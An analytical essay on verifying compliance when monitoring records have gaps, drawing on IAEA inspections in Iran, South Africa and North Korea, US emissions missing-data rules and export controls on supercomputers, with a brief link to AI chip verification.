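Inspections resumed only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, at the start of June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published that week, lists what the agency cannot verify, including the size of Iran's uranium stock, its inventory of centrifuges, and whether it has suspended enrichment. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards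 inspections*. In its report of 13 November, the agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted none of its declared material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's meeting on 19 November were again at Bushehr.

Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which inspectors have never seen, so the agency has never had continuity of knowledge there. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to examine it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

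### What inspectors could still measure

In its September 2025 report, the IAEA says it will not be able to restore its knowledge of centrifuge production, but that the loss of knowledge about the uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". Inspectors can weigh uranium that still exists and measure its enrichment, however long they have been away.

Inspectors would have a good starting point. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, says the agency has records from late May and early June 2025 of the declared material and an accurate count of the tagged cylinders that held it. His paper *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) estimates that the uranium enriched to 60% would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If inspectors found all of them intact, they might learn most of what they need to know about that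 part of the stock from a few days of measurement.

The bombs may have burst some of the cylinders and scattered their contents through rubble that also contains unexploded munitions and toxic chemicals. The plants' records may be under the same rubble. If there were exactly 16 equal cylinders and inspectors recovered 14, the missing two would have held about 55 kg of uranium, with enough uranium-235 for more than one bomb. Iran could say that an explosion had destroyed them. Inspectors would then have to find enough traces in the debris to account for the loss, or else leave it as material unaccounted for. The dust at Tokai raised the same difficulty at a factory that had not been bombed. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) says the agency expects re-establishing a full picture to be long and difficult.

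Small cylinders are also easy to move. In early 2026, the agency saw regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, in satellite pictures. It can't tell from the pictures what the vehicles were doing.

Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them and examine the workshops, but they could not observe what those workshops made between 2021 and 2025. A count would therefore test whether Iran's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. Iran could hand over the recordings made before June 2022, if they survive, but those would not show what the workshops made after it removed the cameras. Production records and purchases of raw materials might narrow the range of estimates, if inspectors could establish that the papers were not backdated. Bombing has made the estimate harder, because inspectors would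 now have to subtract an unknown number of destroyed centrifuges from an unknown number made. Some centrifuges probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The gaps in accounting for uranium and for centrifuges make each other more serious. Missing uranium enriched to 60% would be less alarming if inspectors could show that every centrifuge able to enrich it further was broken or under seal.

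### Iran's reasons

Iran presented its 2021 halt as a response to American sanctions, but it has given other reasons since the attacks. According to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), it suspended cooperation in July 2025 because of security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

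Iran's ambassador to the agency argued at a September board meeting that Iran has not suspended its obligations but is unable to perform them, and that the law of treaties allows for this when events make performance impossible or fundamentally change the circumstances (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He pointed out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In his view, the war directly caused the loss of continuity of knowledge, and Iran is not responsible for it.

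Iran also worries about what happens to the information the agency collects. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked that nobody disclose or exploit what the agency learns. Some outsiders want the agency to publish more. The Institute for Science and International Security complains in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) that the agency's June report gives much less detail on where the uranium may be than Grossi has given in interviews.

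The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and it has proposed a gradual return. The United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi as saying that no technical reason prevents access. The United States took part in the bombing, and the three European countries triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025.

The gap in knowledge about Iran's centrifuges began before the war, so the war can't explain it. It opened when Iran stopped access in 2021 and removed the cameras in 2022. Iran is right that the attacks ended the inspections of June 2025. It also has a real objection to ordinary reporting, because an exact statement of where its uranium is could help someone bomb it, and promises of confidentiality are unlikely to satisfy a state under threat. But the danger at bombed sites doesn't explain why inspectors have had no access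 in recent months to undamaged sites other than Bushehr, although Iran would answer that those could be attacked too.

The agency knows little about what happened during its absence, no matter who is to blame for it. Najafi says that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram, but since June 2025 it has had almost no way to detect a diversion.

### Filling missing hours at power plants

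The American rule for gaps in power plants' emissions records mostly avoids arguments about who is to blame for them. Plants must continuously measure the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in their chimneys, and under the sulphur dioxide trading programme they need an allowance for each ton they emit. If a missing hour counted as zero, a broken monitor would save the plant money. Federal regulations (40 CFR Part 75) therefore require the plant to fill each missing hour with a substitute value, which generally gets higher as the monitor's record gets worse.

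The regulations measure that record as *monitor data availability*. Once a plant has been running long enough, this is the share of its last 8,760 operating hours (the number of hours in a year) for which it has quality-assured data. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, explains the calculation in *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. Hours when the monitor ran but was out of control, for example after failing a calibration test, count as missing.

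The table gives the tiers for sulphur dioxide from the eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last column applies the tiers to an invented example in which a monitor fails for 30 hours. The monitor read 300 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the failure and 320 in the hour after, an average of 310. In its last 720 hours of valid readings, the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of readings did not exceed) was 400 ppm, the 95th was 430 and the highest reading was 520. The plant's maximum potential concentration, a worst case fixed in advance, is 1,500 ppm.

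| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | 30-hour example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of last 720 good hours, or the average if higher | 400 ppm, 77 tons |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile, or the average if higher | 430 ppm, 83 tons |
| 80% to below 90% | Highest of last 720 good hours | The same | 520 ppm, 101 tons |
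| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 1,500 ppm, 290 tons |

The tonnages assume that the plant emits 2 tons an hour at 310 ppm and that the gas flow stays constant. If the concentration really was 310 ppm throughout, the plant emitted 60 tons. It has to account for 17 tons more than that if its monitor is well kept, and 230 tons more if the monitor is badly kept. The rules for nitrogen oxides use the same four tiers but a longer comparison period, usually limited to hours when the plant was running at a similar load.

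Short failures of a good monitor do an honest plant almost no harm, because the average of the neighbouring hours is about as likely to be too low as too high. Repeated failures are more harmful. At 95% availability, a plant that runs all year has lost 438 hours of data, and at 80% it has lost 1,752 hours, or 73 days. The plant recalculates availability for every missing hour, so a monitor that starts an outage at 95.2% could drop below 95% after 18 hours. The missing hours may then take many months of good readings to drop out of the calculation.

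### When an operator would accept the penalty

A rule like this is fair when the operator can prevent or fill the gaps. A power company chooses its monitor, maintains it and can buy a spare. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires no substitute data if a certified backup was measuring while the main monitor was down. Regulators therefore don't have to investigate each failure, which would often mean relying on the company's own account. The rule also works because emissions are counted as a total. If the count is 17 tons too high, the company must surrender 17 more allowances, but nobody has to accuse it of wrongdoing.

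The rule would be less fair where the inspector owns the device and is slow to repair it, or where someone else destroys it. A similar rule for Iran might assume maximum centrifuge production for each month without cameras. That would be reasonable for the period after June 2022, when Iran removed working equipment, but after June 2025 it would hold Iran responsible for the effects of other countries' bombs. Inspectors could still use the maximum as a cautious estimate when deciding how hard to search, without treating it as a finding.

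Operators can exploit a substitute value that is too low. Suppose the plant in the example has a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas, and its emissions rise to 1,500 ppm when the scrubber is off. If the table were the only rule, the plant could switch off both the scrubber and the monitor for 24 hours, then restart the scrubber before the monitor. It would emit about 232 tons and report 48. It could do this on 18 days a year, hide about 3,300 tons, and still have 95% monitor availability. The regulations guard against this by requiring evidence about the scrubber. J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls* reproduces a section that lets plants use certain milder substitute values if other operating data show that the controls were working during the gap.

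Even a high substitute value won't deter an operator who gains more from the gap than he loses. Suppose machine 4 has a quota of 1,200 hours a quarter, and each hour without readings counts as an hour of use. A manager who unplugs the meter for ten hours loses ten hours of quota. He gains nothing if he only wants to run more permitted work than his quota allows, but if he wants the ten hours for forbidden work worth far more to him, he will accept the loss and can do the same again whenever he likes.

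Inspectors enforcing a ban, then, can't set a fair penalty per missing hour. If the penalty is low, the operator can accept it and use the gap for forbidden work, while treating every gap as a violation would find honest operators guilty whenever a fuse blew. Inspectors would face the same choice with devices that record the use of AI chips. A gap can instead trigger a check, such as an immediate visit, a fresh measurement of the stock, or an observer at the operator's expense, as happens to British Columbia skippers who fail an audit. The check deters the operator only if it can still find traces of what he did while the device was off.

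## Reconstructing past use from old records

Inspectors sometimes have to judge a plant that ran for years before they installed any devices there. The IAEA faced this in South Africa, which had enriched uranium since the 1970s in plants closed to inspectors. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement in September. On 30 October it declared its nuclear material, including hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Weighing the declared material couldn't show whether the country had made more and kept some back. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the agency to find out whether the declaration was complete.

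### Fifteen years of plant records

The Pilot Enrichment Plant near Pretoria made all of South Africa's highly enriched uranium. It took in natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and passed it as a gas through a long chain of separating units called *stages*, each of which enriched it a little. Enriched uranium came out at one end and depleted uranium, known as *tails*, at the other. The plant started up in sections from the end of 1974 and made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. By the time inspectors came, workers had removed the stages that did the final enrichment, so nobody could run the plant to test what it could produce.

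South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency's team did not consider them enough. The team also obtained the accounting records, electricity consumption figures from 1980 onwards, the history of the country's uranium flows, and the records of a second, larger plant that made only low-enriched uranium for power stations.

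The team was lucky that these files still existed, because safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years. If the pilot plant had thrown its files away on that schedule, the inspectors would have had no plant records for nearly nine of the twelve years in which it made highly enriched uranium.

The plant's staff had kept different records for different purposes: registers of the uranium that went in and came out, engineers' notes on which stages were working and at what settings, and records of electricity use. Suppose the product register shows 8 kg in a normal month and 4 kg in another. If half the stages were out of service in the 4 kg month and the plant used correspondingly less power, the low figure makes sense. If every stage was running at full power, either the plant had some other problem or somebody left 4 kg out of the register.

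There was too much data to check all of it this way, so the team tested the archive's consistency at random and then closely examined the periods when production had fluctuated. Random checks could catch a false entry anywhere in the archive. The fluctuations deserved more attention because a breakdown and a theft can look alike in a product register.

The longest interruption began in August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that the plant mixed with it. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) dates the restart to April 1980 and the next highly enriched uranium to July 1981, so the plant ran for fifteen months without producing any. The plant had just had a serious accident, and any enrichment plant needs time to fill with partly enriched gas before it can produce highly enriched uranium. But those months would also have been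 a convenient time to remove uranium without recording it. Other drops in output had simpler explanations, such as six months in 1986 when the plant made low-enriched uranium for power station fuel.

The IAEA found the records consistent with one another and with the declared production. The electricity data start only in 1980, so there is the least evidence for 1978 and 1979, when the plant made the uranium for South Africa's first bomb.

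### The gap in the uranium-235

The team also drew up a balance for uranium-235 alone, much like the balance that gives material unaccounted for (MUF). Apart from what stays in the equipment, all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to leave it in the product or in the tails, so

uranium-235 in the highly enriched product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in other products − uranium-235 in the tails

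The two sides did not match, and the agency thought the tails might explain the difference. The plant had measured its enriched uranium about as well as an inspected plant of the time would have, but it had no formal programme for measuring tails, because its managers considered them nearly worthless. The managers had also calculated MUF every year for their financial audits. The team did not use those figures because it considered them too uncertain, partly because the managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain the equipment for a proper stocktaking.

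The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap. Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated it from figures that South African officials had made public and an unpublished figure for the amount of tails. The plant had produced 370,643 kg of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. The resulting error in the balance is

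370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Two standard errors come to 526 kg, the figure South Africa gave. Its officials said this was over five times the actual gap, and Cochran inferred from this that about 88 to 105 kg was missing, less than half a standard error. If the tails contained 0.48% uranium-235 on average instead of 0.456%, nothing was missing.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a balance with an error of 263 kg would have hidden almost any diversion South Africa might have wanted to make. A hundred kilograms is four significant quantities by the IAEA's measure and, by Cochran's, enough for two bombs of South Africa's simple design.

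Cochran proposed measuring the tails properly, and warned that the result could as easily widen the gap as close it. The work would have been difficult and unpleasant. The tails lay in layers in some 600 cylinders, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years, so a sample from the top of a cylinder might not represent the material at the bottom. More uranium was in waste, including old filters, stored in thousands of drums on a hillside. In PNNL's recordings, a former inspector recalls that there were cobras, and that it was hard to take a properly random sample when it might include the last drum in the last row.

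Members of the team made four more visits. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that they questioned officials and re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown. The explanations they obtained substantially reduced the gap. Given the normal uncertainties in such data, the agency considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with the uranium that had entered it.

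So the gap shrank, but the agency did not say that it disappeared. It also did not publish the new figure or say which explanations had reduced the gap, so outsiders can't check the result. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, who later headed the agency's safeguards department, attributes the 1993 conclusion instead to the inclusion of previously unreported uranium from the weapons programme. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's own report that South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and returned it to its Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. That uranium was therefore already in the stock that South Africa declared that October.

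The larger plant's balance also had a gap, which was still unresolved in September 1993. The agency had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. According to the Belfer Center, the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

### An estimate made before seeing the answer

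The 1993 conclusion also rested on a calculation that hardly depended on the tails. The team estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given which stages were running, how well they worked and how much material was lost along the way. The enrichment analyst who did much of this work says in PNNL's recordings that he needed another approach because the data on tails were poor. He and his colleagues reconstructed the plant's fifteen years of operation using hand calculators. He learned how much South Africa had declared only after giving his own estimate of what the plant could reasonably have produced.

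He worked in this order because an estimate like this involves many judgements. Suppose the stages could have made 1,000 kg in perfect conditions, and the evidence allows losses between 20% and 40%, so the answer could be anywhere from 600 to 800 kg. An analyst who knows that the state declared 650 kg may decide, in good faith, that losses of 35% look about right. If he doesn't know, he has to estimate the losses from the evidence alone, and a match then supports the declaration. A mailbox declaration works in a similar way, except that the operator has to commit himself first.

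The analyst still depended on South Africans for much of what he knew about the losses. The plant's gas mixture caused chemical reactions found nowhere else, and he says he would have had "no chance" without the people who had run the plant and the scientists who had tried to fix the problem. These people could have exaggerated the losses to hide a tenth of the product. The agency had some protection against this because it also received technical reports on the losses written while the plant was running. The people who wrote them were trying to make the plant work better and would have gained nothing by misleading their own managers.

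The operator could also have fed the plant low-enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. The plant would then have made more highly enriched uranium with the same amount of enrichment work, so an estimate based on natural uranium would be too low. South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium in 1981, and it withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers. The IAEA analysed samples and found no evidence that any of this uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

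### Dating the paper and ink

All of this would be worthless if someone had written the logs in 1991. South Africa wouldn't allow the originals out of the country, but it let the inspectors take samples. The IAEA gave these to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. All of them found that the dates on the logs were right. According to PNNL's recordings, this was the first time the IAEA had tested whether records were authentic.

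These tests make it very unlikely that officials later rewrote years of logs to show lower production and hide some of the uranium. A 1979 log rewritten in 1990, for example, would have been on the wrong paper or in the wrong ink. The analyst trusted the records because, after reading them for a while, he began to recognise the habits of the individuals who had kept them, which he didn't think anyone could fake. His impression is weaker evidence than a laboratory result, but he read far more pages than the laboratory tested.

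Neither the laboratories nor the analyst could show that an entry was true when it was written. Dating the ink would not expose a lie that a clerk wrote down in 1979. But a clerk would have had little reason to lie, because South Africa refused to let inspectors into the plant and the plant's managers wanted to know how much uranium they had. The logs were probably accurate because they were kept for internal use, like the soundings that ships' engineers note down for themselves. An operator who expects inspections from the first day could falsify his records as he goes along, and dating them would reveal nothing. Computer files are even harder to verify, because they have no ink and anyone who controls the computer can usually change a file's date. Someone has to make a verifiable record of their contents at the time, for example with a hash commitment.

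### What the records left out

When the agency wrote its 1992 report, South Africa had not yet told it about the bombs. Inspectors had visited a military range in the Kalahari Desert that year and seen a building that they were told was a store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for one.

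On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. One former inspector says in PNNL's recordings that the agency would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself, because there was far too much highly enriched uranium for South Africa's research reactor. Cochran's estimates support him. They put the stock at about 662 kg of uranium-235 and the reactor's normal consumption at about 3.6 kg a year, so the stock would have lasted more than 180 years. (South Africa also blended some highly enriched uranium into power station fuel, so it did have another peaceful use for it.)

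Even perfectly accurate registers would have shown how much uranium the plant made, but not the uranium's intended use. The inspectors could suspect that use only because the quantity was so far out of proportion to the declared need.

After the announcement, the team could compare the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the uranium, with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. The IAEA audited the transfers between them and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. The team also matched the numbers on surviving components to the log books for each weapon. The log books were in Afrikaans, so the team leader brought a colleague who could follow it. They spent about four days in a vault checking the documents against each other.

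The evidence on the weapons was much less complete than that on the enrichment plant. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because both organisations regarded it as ordinary metal. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device's parts either. On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, the day before he publicly disclosed that the programme had existed.

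In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert Kelley (2023), who was on the 1993 inspection team in South Africa, draws lessons from the inspections there and in Iraq and Libya. His first is that evidence should not be destroyed before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. South Africa had a reason to destroy its records, though, since documents that prove how a bomb was built may also help someone else build one. The 1993 team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and components, and keeping the archive for only three more months in case questions came up. Afterwards, according to PNNL's recordings, several big trucks full of South African records were driven to the desert, where the records were to be burned.

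The agency then lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that the agency had kept them locked up and shared them with no government, so there were no copies elsewhere. Offices moved and people retired. Some of the files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year. The remaining record is mostly the published conclusions and the memories of people like Kelley.

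### North Korea, 1992

In North Korea, a few physical samples were enough to contradict the operator's account, but inspectors never got the records and access they needed to produce a more accurate one.

North Korea started up a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986. It also had a plant for *reprocessing*, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel. In 1989, it shut the reactor down for 70 days. In its 1992 declaration to the IAEA, North Korea said it had replaced a few hundred damaged fuel elements during the shutdown and reprocessed them once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams of plutonium.

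Plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time someone separates plutonium. If *t* is the number of years since then, the ratio of the two isotopes is

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

One year after reprocessing, plutonium contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 left. The number rises to about 10 after two years and 16 after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, as it declared, all the traces that inspectors found in 1992 should have been about two years old. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) reports that the agency's samples instead indicated at least three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A mixture of the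 oldest and youngest plutonium could appear to have an age in between, but even two different ages would contradict the declaration.

The agency therefore knew that North Korea's account was wrong, but not how much plutonium the country had made. The dating method gives the same result for a gram as for a kilogram. In 70 days, the operators could have removed between half and all of the fuel. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a full core would have contained 8.8 kg of plutonium, about a hundred times the declared amount and slightly more than one significant quantity. Other estimates went as high as 14 kg.

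The missing fuel would have left waste, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection to look for that waste. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States persuaded it to suspend the decision.

North Korea said that operators had replaced a few hundred of the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel elements in 1989. Inspectors could also have tested this claim by measuring the *burn-up* of about 300 elements, provided that they knew where each one had been in the reactor. Burn-up is the energy that fuel has released per kilogram. It rises the longer fuel stays in the reactor, and it rises faster near the centre than near the edge. If operators had replaced a few hundred elements, those elements would have had a much lower burn-up than their neighbours. If they had replaced the whole core, burn-up would have changed smoothly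 from centre to edge.

In the spring of 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor very quickly and apparently mixed up the fuel on purpose, while inspectors could only watch. In June Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said its ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

Christensen and colleagues suggest that antineutrino detectors could have settled the matter without North Korea's records. Reactors emit these particles, which no practical shield can stop, and a detector outside the building could use them to measure power and burn-up. They calculate that such detectors would have shown by the end of 1993 that North Korea had very probably separated at least one bomb's worth of plutonium. They concede that detectors this capable did not exist in the 1990s or when they were writing. North Korea would also have had to let the agency install them.

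### Nuclear archaeology

Investigators could still answer part of the question by examining the graphite in the Yongbyon reactor. *Nuclear archaeology* is the use of a nuclear programme's physical remains to work out what it produced. The physicist Steve Fetter proposed several of its methods in 1993.

Some reactors use graphite to slow down neutrons and sustain the reaction. The graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life while operators change the fuel around it. Even very pure graphite contains traces of boron and titanium. Neutrons use up boron-10 much faster than boron-11 and turn some titanium-48 into titanium-49, so the ratios of these isotopes shift as more neutrons pass through. Inspectors would drill samples at a few hundred points and measure the ratios to map how many neutrons each part of the reactor had received. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so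 they could use this map to calculate how much plutonium the reactor had made in total. A test at a British reactor found the method accurate to within 1–5%, according to Christensen and colleagues.

This method is hard to cheat because the operator would have to replace the reactor's core. But it gives only the total plutonium made over the reactor's lifetime, not when the operator made it or what he did with it. For a small reactor that has made 30 kg, a 5% error is 1.5 kg, less than a bomb's worth. For a programme that has made ten tonnes, the same error is 500 kg, more than sixty bombs' worth. Inspectors have the same difficulty with material balances at large plants.

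Reprocessing waste could provide some of a reactor's missing history. Many isotopes remain in the waste after the plutonium is extracted, and their proportions depend on the reactor, the burn-up and the time since the fuel was removed. Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, tried to infer the history from these proportions. Their program generates a possible history, calculates the isotope ratios it would produce, compares them with the measured ones, and repeats this many times to find the range of histories that fit.

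In a test on 600 simulated samples from three types of reactor, the program identified the right type in 598 cases. In 573, the true values for burn-up, age, original enrichment and power density also all fell within the program's 95% ranges. It did worse when a sample contained waste from two batches of fuel. When both batches had a low burn-up, it mostly failed to recover their histories, although it correctly identified the burn-up as low.

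This matters because countries making plutonium for weapons usually take the fuel out early, at low burn-up, and real waste tanks may hold many batches. The test was also easy. Jung and colleagues had no measurements of real waste, so they produced the test data with the same model that the program used to interpret them. The test therefore could not have revealed an error in the model. They describe the study as exploratory and say a realistic case would be more complex.

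Enrichment plants are harder to investigate than reactors. Fetter proposed measuring uranium-234 and uranium-235 in the tails. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method requires extremely precise measurements of all the tails, none of which can have been blended, and that an operator could defeat it by hiding some containers. South Africa's 600 layered cylinders would have been poorly suited to it.

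One team looked for a record of past use in an enrichment plant's gaskets, the seals between pipes, which are often made of the plastic PTFE. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles, which damage the outer fiftieth of a millimetre of the plastic. After being melted, damaged plastic releases more heat than undamaged plastic as it cools and crystallises. An undamaged sample released 18.9 joules per gram. The team estimated that this would rise to 20.5 after a year next to uranium enriched to 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and to 27.3 after a year next to weapons-grade uranium at 90%. They concluded that the method could detect the production of less than one bomb's worth of uranium.

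Inspectors can't tell from a single gasket whether a plant made a little highly enriched uranium or a lot of low-enriched uranium, although it would take about 280 times as much low-enriched uranium to do the same damage. They could tell with gaskets from several points in the plant. An operator who tried to fake the damage with a particle beam would produce the wrong pattern of damage at different depths. The operator could fit new gaskets, though, and inspectors would then need maintenance records to know how old they were. Connick and colleagues irradiated their samples with an accelerator and have not tested gaskets from a working plant.

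| Evidence | What it could show | Reported accuracy | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Total plutonium made | 1–5% | On a British reactor |
| Used fuel with known positions | Whether operators had swapped fuel | Very roughly 1–5% | Calibrated on British fuel; not carried out in North Korea |
| Isotopes in reprocessing waste | Reactor type, burn-up and age | 573 of 600 single-batch cases fully recovered | Simulation only |
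| Antineutrinos from reprocessing waste | Amount of plutonium separated | About 1.7 kg after a year | Calculation only; background at the surface hundreds of times the signal or more |
| Isotopes in enrichment tails | Past enrichment | No figure given | Works in principle; often impractical |
| Plastic gaskets | Amount and level of enrichment | Better than one bomb's worth | On samples irradiated in a laboratory |

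A method that worked on old enrichment plants would be very useful to governments. The world has more than 1,000 tonnes of weapons-usable uranium, nearly all of it made without inspections. Connick and colleagues cite an estimate that past production is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, which is enough for about 5,000 weapons.

### When a reconstruction can work

Proving a declaration false is easier than proving it true. Inspectors refuted North Korea's declared history with a few traces of plutonium whose age didn't match it. They needed several kinds of evidence to confirm South Africa's declaration, because they had to rule out every plausible way the country could have made more uranium than it declared.

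The inspectors in South Africa had records that people had made for different purposes, without expecting an inspector to read them, so a false figure in one would have contradicted another. They also had physical evidence that didn't depend on what the records said, including the uranium and the age of the paper. Former staff could explain what the numbers meant, and the government let the inspectors go wherever they asked. von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, officials of the IAEA's safeguards department, also stress how much they relied on the South African authorities for access to disused plants and operating archives. An investigation of Iran's unrecorded centrifuge production would start with few of these advantages.

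South Africa's case is partial evidence that the method can work on operators with something to hide. In 1992 the country was hiding an entire weapons programme, yet its uranium records stood up to checking. Its cooperation also gave the inspectors thousands of documents to test against one another, which were much more useful than assurances. However, South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs and wanted the world to believe it.

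Iraq had made no such decision in 1991. Kelley describes a highly uncooperative government and an investigation that needed a large UN operation and many outside experts. In 2003 Iraq cooperated extensively, hoping to delay an invasion. By then the agency had a large standing team that knew the country well, and it thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the invasion still went ahead.

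## Export-controlled computers: usage logs, visits and location checks

South Africa opened its archives only after it had given up its nuclear weapons. A country that sells a machine can demand access much earlier by making it a condition of the sale. The United States began doing this with powerful computers in the 1980s. This is the closest precedent for verifying what AI chips do, because inspectors had to judge the use of a machine that could switch tasks in seconds and made no physical product they could weigh.

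The United States controlled exports of supercomputers mainly because weapons designers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions instead of setting them off. The same computers also had civilian uses, such as forecasting weather and designing cars. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces the controls to the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan of 1984, which covered sales to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. He considers the plan effective until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were hard to acquire or use secretly because they were few and very large, and buyers depended on the manufacturer for long-term support.

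### What the buyer promised

Later rules put the conditions into a standard document, the *security safeguard plan*. Buyers in countries of concern had to sign one before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, would approve the export. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the text, in which the buyer promised to use the computer only for activities BIS had approved, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The buyer also needed permission to transfer the computer to another owner or make it faster.

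The buyer's own security staff did most of the checking. They monitored the computer round the clock, decided who could have an account, and removed any program that broke the conditions. The computer's software had to generate usage logs, which the staff read "to the extent necessary" and kept for at least two years.

BIS could ask for the last two years of records at any time. American officials could also arrive at short notice, analyse the programs, compare current and archived logs with the approved uses, and check that every user was acceptable. The operator kept the logs and read them first, and the plan did not require anyone to send copies to Washington.

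This gave the operator a chance to edit a log before an inspector saw it, which a mailbox declaration would have prevented. The software was supposed to protect the accounting records from tampering, but the operator's own staff ran it. The two-year limit also meant that a forbidden project that ended three years before the first visit could leave no log.

Suppose an inspector finds the log entry "user 14, six hours, monsoon model". If the program is still on the disk, she can read it and run it. But user 14 may have run a forbidden program for those six hours, deleted it and left a real monsoon model under the same name. To detect this, she would have to catch the forbidden program while it was running or find a copy in the archive. She might also need help to recognise it, because weather models and bomb simulations both calculate how fluids move.

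The plan was strictest about remote users. It required BIS approval for any "remote computational access", and an operator who got approval had to keep an audit trail of every user. *Computational access* meant the ability to create, load or run a program, so a bank clerk entering transactions into an approved program did not have it. The distinction made sense because someone who can load his own program can use the machine for anything.

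For most commercial buyers, according to BIS, the plan required only a certificate from the end user, which is a signed promise. Johnston describes a 1991 proposal to extend the checking of logs. A study by the American and Russian academies of sciences recommended looser controls on computers for Russia, with US officials monitoring detailed logs of their use.

### India's two Crays

In the 1980s India's weather service bought a supercomputer from Cray Research, an American manufacturer, to forecast the monsoon. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites a Times of India report that scientists working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had asked to run "urgent calculations" on the computer and been turned away. The Indian press complained of American highhandedness, and Cray's officials cited that complaint as evidence that the safeguards worked.

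The episode is some evidence that the safeguards worked, since the refusal plainly annoyed people who had no reason to make them look good. But it shows only what happened to engineers who openly said what they wanted. If a weather scientist had run a missile calculation under his own account, there would have been no refusal for the newspapers to report. Cray also had a reason to make the safeguards look good, because it was hoping to sell India a second machine.

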